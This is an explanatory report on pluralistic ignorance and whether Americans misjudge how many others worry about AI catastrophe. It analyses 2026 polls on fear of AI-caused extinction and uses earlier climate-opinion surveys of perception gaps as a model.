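# Pluralistic ignorance about how many people worry about AI catastrophe

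## What pluralistic ignorance is and how it is measured

Pluralistic ignorance is a shared error about what other members of a group think or feel. Social scientists mostly use the term for groups whose members share a view but believe it is rare. This report concerns worry about AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably severe and lasting disaster caused by AI. Large shares of Americans told pollsters in 2026 that they have this worry, but they may not know how many others share it.

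Suppose one of ten guests at a dinner believes that AI could end in disaster. When the conversation turns to a chatbot that planned somebody's holiday, she guesses that two of the other nine share her worry, so she says nothing. If five of the others are in fact worried, and each stays quiet because of much the same guess, then six of the ten guests are keeping quiet about a view that most of the table holds. Measurement is needed to distinguish this from other explanations that fit her silence equally well. She may be right that hardly anybody agrees with her, or she may know that most do and still prefer to talk about holidays.

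Her worry is a first-order belief, a belief about the issue itself. Her guess about the others is a second-order belief, a belief about what other people think, and surveys usually collect it as an estimated percentage. The perception gap compares the two across a whole group:

perception gap = actual share who hold the view − average estimate of that share

Suppose 60% of a town's residents worry about AI catastrophe, but their guesses at that figure average 40%. The perception gap is the actual figure minus the average guess, or 20 percentage points. A negative gap would mean that residents overestimate the worry. Research on climate opinion uses the term "false social reality" for cases where nearly everyone mistakes a majority for a minority. The opposite is common knowledge, in which everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Some AI campaigners hope to create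 common knowledge.

According to the review *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), only a group can be pluralistically ignorant, so a resident who guesses 10% is just individually mistaken. For the town to be pluralistically ignorant, its residents' errors must lean in the same direction, so that averaging does not cancel them out.

### From Allport to Princeton

The American psychologist Floyd Allport described the idea behind pluralistic ignorance in his 1924 book *Social Psychology*. He wrote of an "impression of universality", in which people in a community act on attitudes they believe everyone around them shares. A citizen's feeling for the nation, for example, draws on a mental picture of countless others who feel the same way. Allport thought this impression did much to hold groups together. It can also be false, and he wrote of an "illusion" of universality too. He traced the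 illusion to people's need to know what their peers feel and do, which they have to infer from limited information. Many later writers cite the 1924 book for the term "pluralistic ignorance", but *A century of pluralistic ignorance* traces the term to a 1931 book that Allport wrote with his student Daniel Katz.

That book already contained a complete example. Katz had surveyed college students about their fraternities, which are private social clubs on American campuses. Most White members voted to keep racial minorities out, yet said in the survey that they had no personal objection to admitting them. People often go along with a majority, but these tolerant members were the majority. Their other answers showed that they believed they were the minority.

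Few psychologists took up the idea. Psychology's main publication database lists 13 entries for the term in the five decades after it was coined, fewer than for 2022 alone. Sociologists and opinion researchers kept using it and extended it from campuses to the whole country. In the 1970s O'Gorman, and separately Fields and Schuman, found White Americans who had privately stopped supporting segregation but went along with it because they thought most other White Americans still supported it. The case of AI resembles these national studies much more than it resembles a study of a fraternity, because members of a national public can observe only a small fraction of one another.

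The standard modern demonstration of pluralistic ignorance is a set of four studies that Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller published in 1993 on Princeton University students' attitudes to drinking. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), which reruns classic psychology experiments on language models, describes the designs of three of the four studies. In the first, 132 undergraduates rated on an 11-point scale how comfortable they were with drinking on campus, and then how comfortable the average student was. They also marked the range of the scale in which they thought half of all students fell. Students rated themselves less comfortable than the average student. They also overestimated how closely their peers agreed with one another, which is the illusion Allport described.

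The second study, with 242 students, added a question about friends and varied whether students rated themselves or others first. The order matters because students who have just rated themselves might adjust their ratings of others to fit. The pattern held in either order, and students thought that even their friends were more comfortable with drinking than they were.

In another of their studies, Prentice and Miller followed students through a semester. The men's attitudes moved toward what they wrongly believed the average student thought, but the women's did not. A mistaken second-order belief seems to have changed the men's first-order belief. Such an error could in principle become true if enough people adopt the opinion they had wrongly attributed to everyone else.

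Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, put the same pair of questions to new Princeton students in September. On a scale from 1 to 11, the 143 students whom they later questioned again rated their own comfort with drinking at 6.98 on average and estimated the average student's at 7.76. Four to six months later, the figures were 7.06 and 7.31. The difference was real but small, less than one point at its widest, and both averages were on the comfortable side of the midpoint. These students were fairly comfortable with drinking and thought others were slightly more so, so this was hardly a case of a majority secretly disapproving.

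A 1986 survey by Perkins and Berkowitz, which Schroeder and Prentice also describe, produced a much starker result. Students chose one of five statements about drinking as their own view and one as the general view on campus. Almost two thirds chose as their own the moderate statement that getting drunk now and then is acceptable if it does not interfere with grades or responsibilities. Fewer than 20% chose either of the two more permissive statements, yet over 60% picked one of those two as the campus view. Most students had therefore mistaken a minority position for the prevailing one. A difference between two averages on a scale cannot establish this by itself, so testing whether people mistake a worried majority for a minority requires data on the share of people who hold each view.

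### Neighbouring ideas

Pluralistic ignorance is easy to confuse with the false consensus effect, because both concern guesses about other people and their names suggest that they can't occur together. In the false consensus effect, people who hold a view give higher estimates of its popularity than people who don't. Ross and colleagues demonstrated it in 1977 with 504 Stanford undergraduates. In one part of the work, as Liu and colleagues summarise it, 104 students imagined being asked to wear a sandwich board with a message on it. They said whether they would agree and estimated what percentage of their peers would make the same choice. Students who would agree gave higher estimates of how many would agree than students who would refuse, and students who would refuse gave higher estimates of how many would refuse.

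This is a comparison between two camps within a group, and it leaves open whether the group as a whole guesses too high or too low. Return to the town where 60% of residents are worried, and set beside it a second town with the same share:

| Share worried: 60% in both | Average guess of the worried | Average guess of the unworried | Average of all guesses | Perception gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
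| First town | 46% | 31% | 40% | 20 points |
| Second town | 66% | 51% | 60% | 0 points |

The false consensus effect is the same size in both towns, with worried residents guessing 15 points higher than their unworried neighbours. In the second town the errors cancel out, and the average guess is exactly right. In the first town, even the worried residents guess 14 points too low. So a survey in which worried people give the higher estimates is not evidence for or against pluralistic ignorance.

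Preference falsification means publicly voicing a view that one does not hold. *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance* (Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand, 2026) presents a mathematical model that distinguishes it from pluralistic ignorance. Each person in the model has a private attitude y to some new norm, between −1 (against) and 1 (for), and an estimate ỹ of the average attitude in the population. Each person also takes a public action x, which is 1 for supporting the norm, −1 for opposing it and 0 for staying out of it. Someone with y = 0.5 who chooses x = −1 is falsifying a preference. The dinner guest, at x = 0, is only silent, but she would be falsifying if she laughed and called the whole subject hype. Pluralistic ignorance is a systematic difference between people's estimates ỹ and the true average of y.

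Preference falsification and pluralistic ignorance can each occur without the other. Courtiers who all praise a king they despise, while knowing that the others are pretending too, falsify their preferences without misjudging anyone. In a model by Gavrilets and colleagues, pluralistic ignorance can arise without silence or deception when private attitudes change and beliefs about other people lag behind. The two often occur together because false statements are poor evidence of what people think. But a study that finds people misstate their views has not yet measured what they believe about other people's views.

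A perception gap can also reflect a plain lack of information. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* adopts O'Gorman's strict definition, under which a pluralistically ignorant group is "confidently mistaken" about where it stands, as opposed to unsure. Surveys can struggle to tell the two apart. If 60% of a town's residents are worried, but none of them know the figure and they all guess 50%, the perception gap is 10 points even though nobody firmly holds a false belief. Asking respondents how sure they are would help. So would asking them about a view that only a minority holds, because people who guess near the middle of the scale will overestimate it. Gavrilets and colleagues cite international results on affirmative action in which people underestimate approval in countries where a majority approves and overestimate it where a minority does. Guessing near the middle would produce this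 pattern, although other things could too.

### What a study of worry about AI would have to show

To show pluralistic ignorance about worry over AI, a study must measure both the share of people who are worried and people's estimates of that share, using the same wording and population, and find a systematic difference between the two.

Ordinary polls measure the share of people who worry about AI catastrophe, but people who think they are alone in a view may hide it from an interviewer as they hide it from their neighbours. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots*, a paper on teaching machines social norms, raises this objection to questionnaires in general. A poll would then understate the worry and make the perception gap look smaller than it is. The error could also run the other way, if respondents say they are concerned because concern sounds responsible. Anonymous answers reduce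 both risks. Agreement in a poll also doesn't establish salience, which is how much an issue occupies people unprompted. Someone who agrees that AI could threaten human survival may rarely think about it.

Respondents' estimates of how many people worry must refer to the same worry that the poll measures. Schroeder and Prentice did this by asking "How comfortable are you with students' drinking habits?" and then repeating the question with the average Princeton student in place of "you". A survey about AI could easily get this wrong. "Worried about AI" covers lost jobs and faked videos as well as extinction, so a guess at how many Americans are worried about AI is hard to compare with a poll on human survival. Asking respondents whether they worry more than the average American would also be a poor substitute for asking them to estimate a percentage. People tend to see themselves as better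 than average in desirable qualities (psychologists call this the false uniqueness effect), so those who regard their worry as a sign of foresight might say they worry more than average for that reason alone.

The result also depends on the population studied. In *The Illusion of Disapproval*, a study of attitudes to tattooed teachers in Hungary, members of four educational groups reported more acceptance of such teachers than they attributed to others. The gap was much narrower among working teachers, who have the most direct access to their colleagues' views. Someone worried about AI catastrophe might likewise estimate her friends' concern accurately but misjudge the country's, so a survey about one group would not show how well she judges the other.

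A few wild guesses can pull down the average guess even when most people are roughly right, so a study should report how many respondents err on each side. *Young people's overestimation of peer substance use* cites a national survey of American college students in which 71% overestimated how much their peers drank. The direction of the error is unknown until someone measures it. In the early 1970s, students at Vassar College, a campus with a liberal reputation, thought their peers were more liberal than they were, and people could similarly overestimate worry about AI.

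A study could establish all of this without showing that anyone keeps quiet. The claim that misjudging others causes silence needs separate evidence, and the Princeton work shows how hard that is to get. Prentice and Miller's remaining study asked 94 students about a university ban on beer kegs. Those who felt more out of step with the average student's opinion of the ban scored lower on measures of social action and higher on alienation from the university, even though the distance they felt was illusory. The correlation is consistent with two explanations: feeling alone may have made them withdraw, or students who were already withdrawn may have come to feel alone. For AI, a study would have to measure who raises the subject and whether the same people raise it more often once their estimate of how many others worry has changed.

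## How many people worry about AI catastrophe

A perception gap is the difference between people's guesses about how many others hold a view and the share who actually hold it, so a researcher has to establish the actual share first. For worry about AI catastrophe, that share depends on the question asked. In 2026 polls, between about a quarter and almost three quarters of Americans said they feared for humanity's survival or thought AI was likely to end it. The same guess can therefore be far below one poll's result and above another's.

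### The polls of September 2026

The highest figure comes from the Quinnipiac University Poll, in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September. It asked American adults: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" 38% said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, for a total of 73%. Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all.

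This wording makes it easy to express concern. It is about future AI systems that "could potentially" pose a threat, and a threat to survival may not end in extinction. Someone who thinks the chance of disaster is one in a hundred can truthfully say that she is somewhat concerned. Roser (2026) compares American surveys about AI in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, and takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk to humanity's survival. That is probably right, but the answers don't show how big people think the risk is.

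These figures also don't show what kind of catastrophe people have in mind. When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. So some of the 73% may be thinking of a terrorist using AI, and others of an AI that escapes human control.

A figure of 63% also circulated that month, as in the headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). It is the share of US adults who saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, in a poll for the news outlet Politico. The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online on 13–15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it "almost certain", 20% saw a significant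 risk and 26% a moderate one. The Urdu-language outlet Express News (2026) reported that 15% saw a very small risk, 7% saw none and 15% were unsure.

This is a worried majority only if it includes the people who answered "moderate". Without them, the figure drops to 37%. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported the same poll, but the most common answer was "moderate", which suggests something milder than terror.

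The two polls may be closer than their totals suggest. Only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer, while 15% of Politico's said they were unsure. Excluding those unsure respondents raises the share of Politico's sample who saw at least a moderate risk from 63% to 74%, close to Quinnipiac's 73%. The questions differ too much for this similarity to prove anything, but the calculation shows how much an "unsure" option can lower a headline figure.

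In a CBS News poll published on 18 September, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and the public preferred slowing AI development to stopping it (*Will AI harm humans?*). Harm to people can be much less severe than the end of humanity, so the poll doesn't show that most Americans worry about catastrophe.

### Changes since 2023

The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are, "if at all", that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Repeating the same question can show whether worry has grown, which a single poll can't. The outcome is more severe than the threat to survival in Quinnipiac's question, and the words "if at all" make it easier to express no concern.

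In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about AI catastrophe. It found that 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46%, while 23% and 17% chose the two lower levels of concern and 13% were unsure. When YouGov (2023) repeated the question with 1,989 adults that November, 18% were very concerned and 25% somewhat concerned, a total of 43%, while 24% and 23% chose the two lower levels and 11% were unsure. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reported a survey of 1,110 adults, conducted from 27 November to 3 December 2024, in which 36% were concerned about AI catastrophe.

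Worry about AI ending humanity also differs by political ideology, which national figures don't show. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* (September 2026) found that the share of liberals who were worried had risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives had barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Conservatives had been slightly more likely than liberals to worry in 2023, but were now 17 percentage points less likely.

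Other polls from 2026 also find Democrats more worried than Republicans, by margins that vary a good deal:

- In Politico's poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, against 60% of Donald Trump's voters. The two camps were equally likely to call it almost certain.
- In a poll on 18–21 September for The Economist, 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).
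- In a survey that the Pew Research Center carried out in June, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, as Roser notes.

The political split may be recent. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning and decision-making, measured 16 concerns about AI and found no statistically significant effect of political alignment on overall concern. All the personal characteristics in its model explained only 8% of the variation between people. But averaging the 16 concerns could hide a divide over one of them, so this result does not rule out an earlier split over extinction.

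The evidence that most conservatives worry about AI catastrophe is weaker than the evidence that most Americans do. Sixty percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, but only 44% of conservatives were concerned that it will end the human race. The two groups overlap, so most of this gap probably comes from differences between the questions.

People who are more familiar with AI seem to worry more about it. In its 2023 polling, YouGov found that 37% of people who never used AI tools were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 63% of those who used them somewhat or very often. In the late 2024 survey, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% overall. Using AI may alarm people, or people who take it seriously for other reasons may both use it and worry about it.

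### Concern and probability

The word "concerned" is ambiguous, as the research organisation Rethink Priorities noticed when it set out to replicate YouGov's work with its own poll of 2,444 US adults in April 2023. A respondent who says she is concerned about human extinction might mean that she thinks it is probable, that it would be terrible, or that the thought makes her anxious. Almost anybody could be concerned in the sense that extinction would be terrible.

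Rethink Priorities asked separately how likely people thought AI was to cause human extinction. It estimated that 9% of adults thought this at least moderately likely within ten years and 22% within fifty. Both figures are far below the 46% who told YouGov the same month that they were concerned.

A newer poll also found that only a minority think extinction is likely. The Argument, an American magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). This poll came before the September warnings, so the share may since have risen. Even so, many more Americans seem to be concerned about AI catastrophe than expect it. It is reasonable to be concerned about a catastrophe without expecting it, just as it is reasonable to insure a house without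 expecting a fire.

Answers to questions about likelihood are also hard to interpret. In YouGov's 2023 polling, which set no time limit, 44% called AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. That is twice the share Rethink Priorities found for a fifty-year horizon, although the two polls also used different answer scales. Of the same YouGov respondents, 70% thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to end humanity, 62% thought so of an act of God and 25% of an alien invasion. Given the figure for aliens, some of the 44% for AI probably reflects a readiness to call any named disaster "somewhat likely".

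Fewer people name AI when they have to choose one threat. In early 2023, Rethink Priorities asked respondents to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction, and only 4% picked AI, while 42% picked nuclear war. This doesn't contradict the higher figures, because someone can worry about AI and still think nuclear war is more likely.

### Other things that move the numbers

Naming AI in the question may also matter. Between 18 February and 1 March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens how concerned they were that a technology would cause the end of the human race on Earth. The question did not name a specific technology. YouGov found that 14% were very concerned, 26% somewhat concerned, 26% not very concerned and 19% not at all concerned. It reported the total share concerned as 41%, which differs from the sum of the first two figures because of rounding. Democrats were again more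 likely to be concerned than Republicans, by 46% to 37%.

Anyone concerned that AI will end the human race should logically be concerned that a technology will, so the 41% should be at least as high as the figure for AI alone at that time. If it was lower, some respondents who heard only "a technology" probably did not think of AI. Part of the concern in other polls would then be a response to the mention of AI. The comparison with Quinnipiac's 73% is rough, though, because the two polls were seven months apart and their wording differed in several ways.

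A middle option also draws people away from either side. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026. Asked about the increased use of AI in daily life, 52% said they were more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned, and 37% equally concerned and excited. Quinnipiac's survival question has no midpoint, so people with mild or mixed feelings had to choose between "somewhat concerned" and "not so concerned". The 35% who chose "somewhat concerned" count towards the 73%. In Politico's poll, "moderate" is in the middle of the scale and counts as worry.

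A question that invites a yes can also inflate agreement, because some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer puts to them. Survey researchers call this agreement bias. Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked 2,000 adults on 6–11 September 2025 whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, and gave weapons of mass destruction and the blackmail of users as examples. 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. The question mentions no benefits, suggests the answer and asks only what AI could do, so a no is hard to interpret. This 63% is unrelated to the 63% in Politico's poll a year later.

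Checklists tend to understate worry, because respondents can easily skip items that apply to them. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), 1,099 adult citizens surveyed from 31 March to 2 April 2026 ticked the feelings they had about advances in AI. "Cautious" came first with 54%, followed by "concerned" with 47%, and only 23% ticked "scared". In the June survey by the Pew Research Center, respondents chose between three statements comparing concern with excitement, and 89% chose one that included concern. Pew asked about a slightly different subject, AI in daily life, but much of the difference in results probably comes from the format.

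Pollsters also recruit respondents in different ways. Quinnipiac called randomly generated landline and mobile numbers for a poll in March 2026, while YouGov draws its respondents from a panel that people sign up for. Roser left opt-in polls like YouGov's out of his comparison because they can be badly biased. His example is an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, while Pew found 3% when it asked a randomly recruited panel the same question. An error of 17 points matters most for small shares, such as the 14% who were very concerned about a technology ending the human race, and would not by itself turn a large majority into a minority.

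The September polls are also harder to interpret because they followed widely reported warnings from leaders of AI companies. Broader attitudes to AI hardly changed. In March, 55% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in September 53% did. In Pew's surveys, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The warnings could still have raised fear for human survival in particular. Pollsters would have to repeat the same questions in a quieter month to find out whether 73% is a peak.

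### How much people think about it

In the same poll in which 27% of voters called extinction from AI likely, only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. According to Jain, 25% of all voters called extinction likely but did not list AI, which is more than nine in ten of those who called it likely. That leaves only about 2% who did both, so most of the 6% who listed AI presumably had something else in mind, such as jobs.

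The title of Jain's article goes too far in saying that these voters "don't care". A voter who can list only two issues may fear extinction in some later decade but still choose prices and health care because they affect her this year. Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs gave a more careful explanation, arguing that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. Jain compared this to abortion, where polls did not show how badly the end of Roe v. Wade would hurt Republicans until it happened.

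AI looks far more important in polls that let people rate every issue highly than in polls that make them choose. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported in October on a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But about as many said the same of protecting the workforce, and most also rated economic growth and the environment as highly important. One person the reporters interviewed, a truck driver in Minnesota, said his main concern about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

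Worry about AI was also low in 2023, when Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried in daily life about AI's negative effects on themselves and on society. It estimated that 72% of adults worried only a little or not at all, 21% a fair amount, and fewer than 10% a lot or more. The question covered every kind of harm, so daily worry about extinction alone must have been rarer. Worry was more closely associated with expecting AI to do more harm than good than with expecting extinction. The figures are more than three years old and predate most of the growth in AI use, so they don't show how often Americans think about AI now.

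The most direct evidence on how extinction compares with other worries about AI comes from the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 respondents. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people. Messages about existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it, had the least potential in every demographic group.

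Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers that have no counterpart in their own lives. These ideas come from general psychology, and the ranking of messages does not show which of them apply, if any. The researchers also discuss a possible counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which affected public opinion about nuclear war. They argue that nuclear destruction was not abstract to people then, because they had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War.

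The message test measures whether a message moves people, not whether they already worry. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves cite polls in which around 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI. They also wrote in November 2025 that there was no strong evidence of growing public concern about existential risks from AI. That statement is now out of date because YouGov's polling later found a rise in concern among liberals, but the rise doesn't show that a message about extinction would now do better in a test.

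Low salience is another possible explanation for silence about AI catastrophe, besides pluralistic ignorance. Many people who tell a pollster they are concerned may stay quiet because the subject isn't on their minds. Correcting their estimate of how many others worry would do little to get them to speak up.

### Outside the United States

The figures from other countries are mostly about AI in general. King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over in the United Kingdom on 16–22 April 2026. The most common answer, given by 41%, was agreement that they were afraid of AI, while 28% chose "neither agree nor disagree". The question did not specify a particular danger. Only 24% agreed that AI is positive for humanity.

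YouGov (2023) has asked Britons to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. In 2016 only 5% chose robots or AI, and in 2023 the company reported a rise of ten points, after a year in which ChatGPT and experts' warnings had been in the news. Like the single-choice question in the United States, this question measures how AI ranks against other threats, so it misses anyone who worries a great deal about AI but worries more about three other threats.

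In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation also surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Without prompting, people ranked AI as a less important problem than war, unemployment, mental health and climate change. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Women and people on lower incomes were more concerned about its negative effects than respondents overall. Americans are therefore not alone in being uneasy about AI while giving it low priority, but these results don't establish that a majority in any European country fears for human survival.

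### When "the majority is worried" is true

The table sets the main American measures side by side, from the highest share to the lowest.

| What people said | Source and date | Share | Majority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 73% | Yes |
| At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | Politico poll in The Express Tribune, September 2026 | 63% | Yes, if "moderate" counts as worry |
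| Concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov, September 2026 | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives | Among liberals only |
| Concerned that a technology will end the human race | YouGov, February–March 2026 | 41% | No |
| Very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 38% | No |
| A significant risk or near certainty that AI could destroy humanity | Politico poll in The Express Tribune, September 2026 | 37% | No |
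| Worry at least a fair amount about AI in daily life | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 28% | No |
| Extinction because of AI is likely | Jain, May–June 2026 | 27% | No |
| AI is one of my top two issues | Jain, May–June 2026 | 6% | No |

Most Americans express at least some concern that AI could threaten human survival when a pollster raises the subject. Strong concern and the belief that extinction is likely are both minority views, and only a small minority consider AI a leading political issue.

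Suppose a woman guesses that 45% of Americans are worried about AI wiping out humanity. Her guess is 28 points too low compared with the answers to Quinnipiac's question, but 18 points too high if by "worried" she meant people who think extinction is likely. Researchers can tell whether she is wrong, and in which direction, only if their survey uses the same wording to ask people about their own worry and to ask them how many others are worried.

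## What climate surveys found about misjudged public concern

The idea that people underestimate worry about AI comes from research on climate change. For more than a decade, researchers have asked people for their views on global warming and how many others they think agree. The average guess has usually been too low, often by more than 20 percentage points. But most of these surveys asked about belief in global warming, support for climate policies or willingness to pay, and few asked about worry.

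### Americans in 2021

The closest model for a survey about AI is the one in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (Sparkman, Geiger and Weber, 2022), because it included a question about worry. In April and May 2021, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 6,119 American adults from a panel built to represent the country. Ipsos stopped recruiting in a state once it had 250 people there, which left room for more respondents from small states. It then weighted the answers so that small states did not count too heavily in the national figures.

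Respondents estimated what percentage of Americans were at least "somewhat" worried about climate change, giving any number from 0 to 100. They then estimated support for four climate policies in the same way, and answered again for their own state. Sparkman and colleagues took the actual percentages from polls that the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication ran the same year, also through Ipsos and with the same descriptions of the policies.

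| View | Actual share | Average estimate | Perception gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat worried about climate change | 66% | 43% | 23 points |
| For a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, with equal cuts to other taxes | 67% | 37% | 30 points |
| For solar and wind power on public land | 80% | 43% | 37 points |
| For 100% renewable electricity by 2035 | 66% | 43% | 23 points |
| For a Green New Deal, a large programme of clean energy and jobs | 66% | 38% | 28 points |

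Sparkman and colleagues report an average estimate of 39.5% for renewable electricity. This figure is probably a slip, because their confidence interval for the gap, 21.9 to 23.2 points, fits only an estimate of about 43%.

Depending on the item, between 79% and 88% of respondents guessed too low. Many guesses clustered around 50% and 25%, although 75% is equally round and would have been much closer. Sparkman and colleagues called the result a false social reality because supporters of these policies outnumber opponents about two to one, while Americans believe nearly the reverse.

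Their summary figure, that 80–90% of Americans underestimate these views, includes people who guessed too low but still knew that a majority held them. For example, someone might guess 55% when the actual share is 66%. The share who mistook the majority for a minority must therefore be smaller than 80–90%, but it was still large, since most respondents guessed that less than half of Americans worry about climate change.

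The actual share of worried Americans is also less certain than it appears in the table. Yale's pollsters had asked about worry over "global warming", while Sparkman and colleagues asked for estimates of worry over "climate change". In another national poll from early 2021, which used the phrase "global climate change", 72% were at least somewhat concerned. With that figure, the gap between the actual and estimated shares is 29 points instead of 23.

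### Party, state and news

Democrats, Independents and Republicans all gave average estimates below 50% for every item. Republicans guessed 5 to 12 points lower than Democrats, which fits the false consensus effect, since fewer Republicans support these policies. But this gap was much smaller than the error the parties shared. Respondents' estimates of national support were close to the actual level of support among Republicans. For the carbon tax and for renewable energy on public land, the estimates were lower than even Republican support.

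Sparkman and colleagues did not ask respondents whether they were worried, so political views have to serve as a proxy for worry. Averaged over the items, respondents who described themselves as very liberal guessed 22 points too low, and those who described themselves as very conservative guessed 33 points too low. Most very liberal Americans presumably worry about climate change, so their 22-point error is good but indirect evidence that worried people underestimate how many others are worried.

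Residents of every state underestimated national worry about climate change and national support for the policies. The size of the error varied little with a state's politics. Estimates were 25.5 points too low in the states that Joe Biden won by the widest margins in 2020 and 28.1 points too low in the states that Donald Trump won by the widest margins. The difference between states with many climate protests and states with few was similar. People also judged opinion in their own state no more accurately than opinion in the whole country, perhaps because even a state is far too large to know firsthand.

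Education made little difference either. People with doctorates guessed 27 points too low, and people who had completed 12 years of school without a diploma guessed 28 points too low. Race made more difference, with white respondents guessing 25 points too low and Black respondents 35.

Regular users of every kind of news outlet gave estimates that were 25 to 30 points too low. The error was somewhat smaller among people who followed public radio, national newspapers or the main television networks, and somewhat larger among those who followed Fox News or other conservative outlets. It was also larger among followers of small liberal outlets such as *The Nation*. Sparkman and colleagues suggest these people know their news source is unusual and so assume few others share their views. Because people choose their news, these correlations don't show that any outlet misled its audience.

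### Earlier surveys in the United States and China

For *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs* (2017), Mildenberger and Tingley collected opinions and estimates from the same people, whereas Sparkman and colleagues had to compare one group's estimates with another group's opinions. In March 2014, 1,815 Americans from an online panel said whether they agreed that global warming is happening, that human activity causes it, and that most scientists think human activity causes it. They then estimated what percentage of the US population would agree with each statement.

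Three quarters agreed that global warming is happening. People who agreed with a statement gave higher estimates of agreement than people who disagreed, but both groups guessed too low on all three statements. This is evidence that people who hold a majority view can underestimate how common it is, and it is more direct than the evidence from the 2021 survey. About a tenth of respondents answered "don't know", and Mildenberger and Tingley counted them as disagreeing. This lowered the measured share who agreed, so if anything it made the gap between that share and people's guesses look smaller.

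A February 2015 survey of 1,659 people in China found the same pattern of underestimation. The result is weaker evidence for belief in global warming, because 98% of respondents believed it was happening, so almost any wrong guess would be an underestimate. Respondents also estimated support for a price on carbon pollution and for an international treaty, where there was more room to guess too high or too low.

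In another of their American surveys, most of the perception gap came from people who held the minority view. In March 2015, 64% of Americans expected the United States to meet the goals of a new climate agreement with China. Those who expected this guessed on average that 59% of Americans agreed with them. The rest guessed that 40% of Americans expected it. Together these figures imply an average guess of about 52%, which is about 12 points too low, but the majority's average guess was only 5 points too low. If worry about AI followed the same pattern, a survey could find a sizeable perception gap even though most worried people had a fairly good idea of how many others were worried. The gap would then be a poor explanation for their silence.

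Mildenberger and Tingley also asked people to write down the reasons others would give for believing or not believing in climate change. Believers and doubters largely agreed on what each side's reasons were. So people seem to have misjudged how many others disagreed with them, but not why.

### The survey of 125 countries

The largest survey on the subject covered nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. *Why we (mistakenly) think nobody else cares about climate change* (Zanin, 2026) cites its main finding that 69% of people were willing to give 1% of their income to fight global warming, but respondents' average estimate of that share was 43%.

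Both figures come from interviews by the polling company Gallup in 2021 and 2022, mostly by telephone in richer countries and face to face in poorer ones. Interviewers asked people whether they were willing to give up 1% of their household's monthly income to fight global warming. The 69% is the share who said yes, with each country weighted by its population. Interviewers then said they were asking 100 other people in the country the same question, and asked how many would be willing. The 43% is the average of these guesses, weighted the same way.

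For the second question, respondents guessed only about their own country, although Zanin describes it as a guess about people worldwide. The 26-point gap is therefore an average of many national gaps. The average guess was too low in all 125 countries, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one. 81% of respondents underestimated the figure for their country, and 73% did so by more than ten points. Among those who answered both questions, the gap was 29 points.

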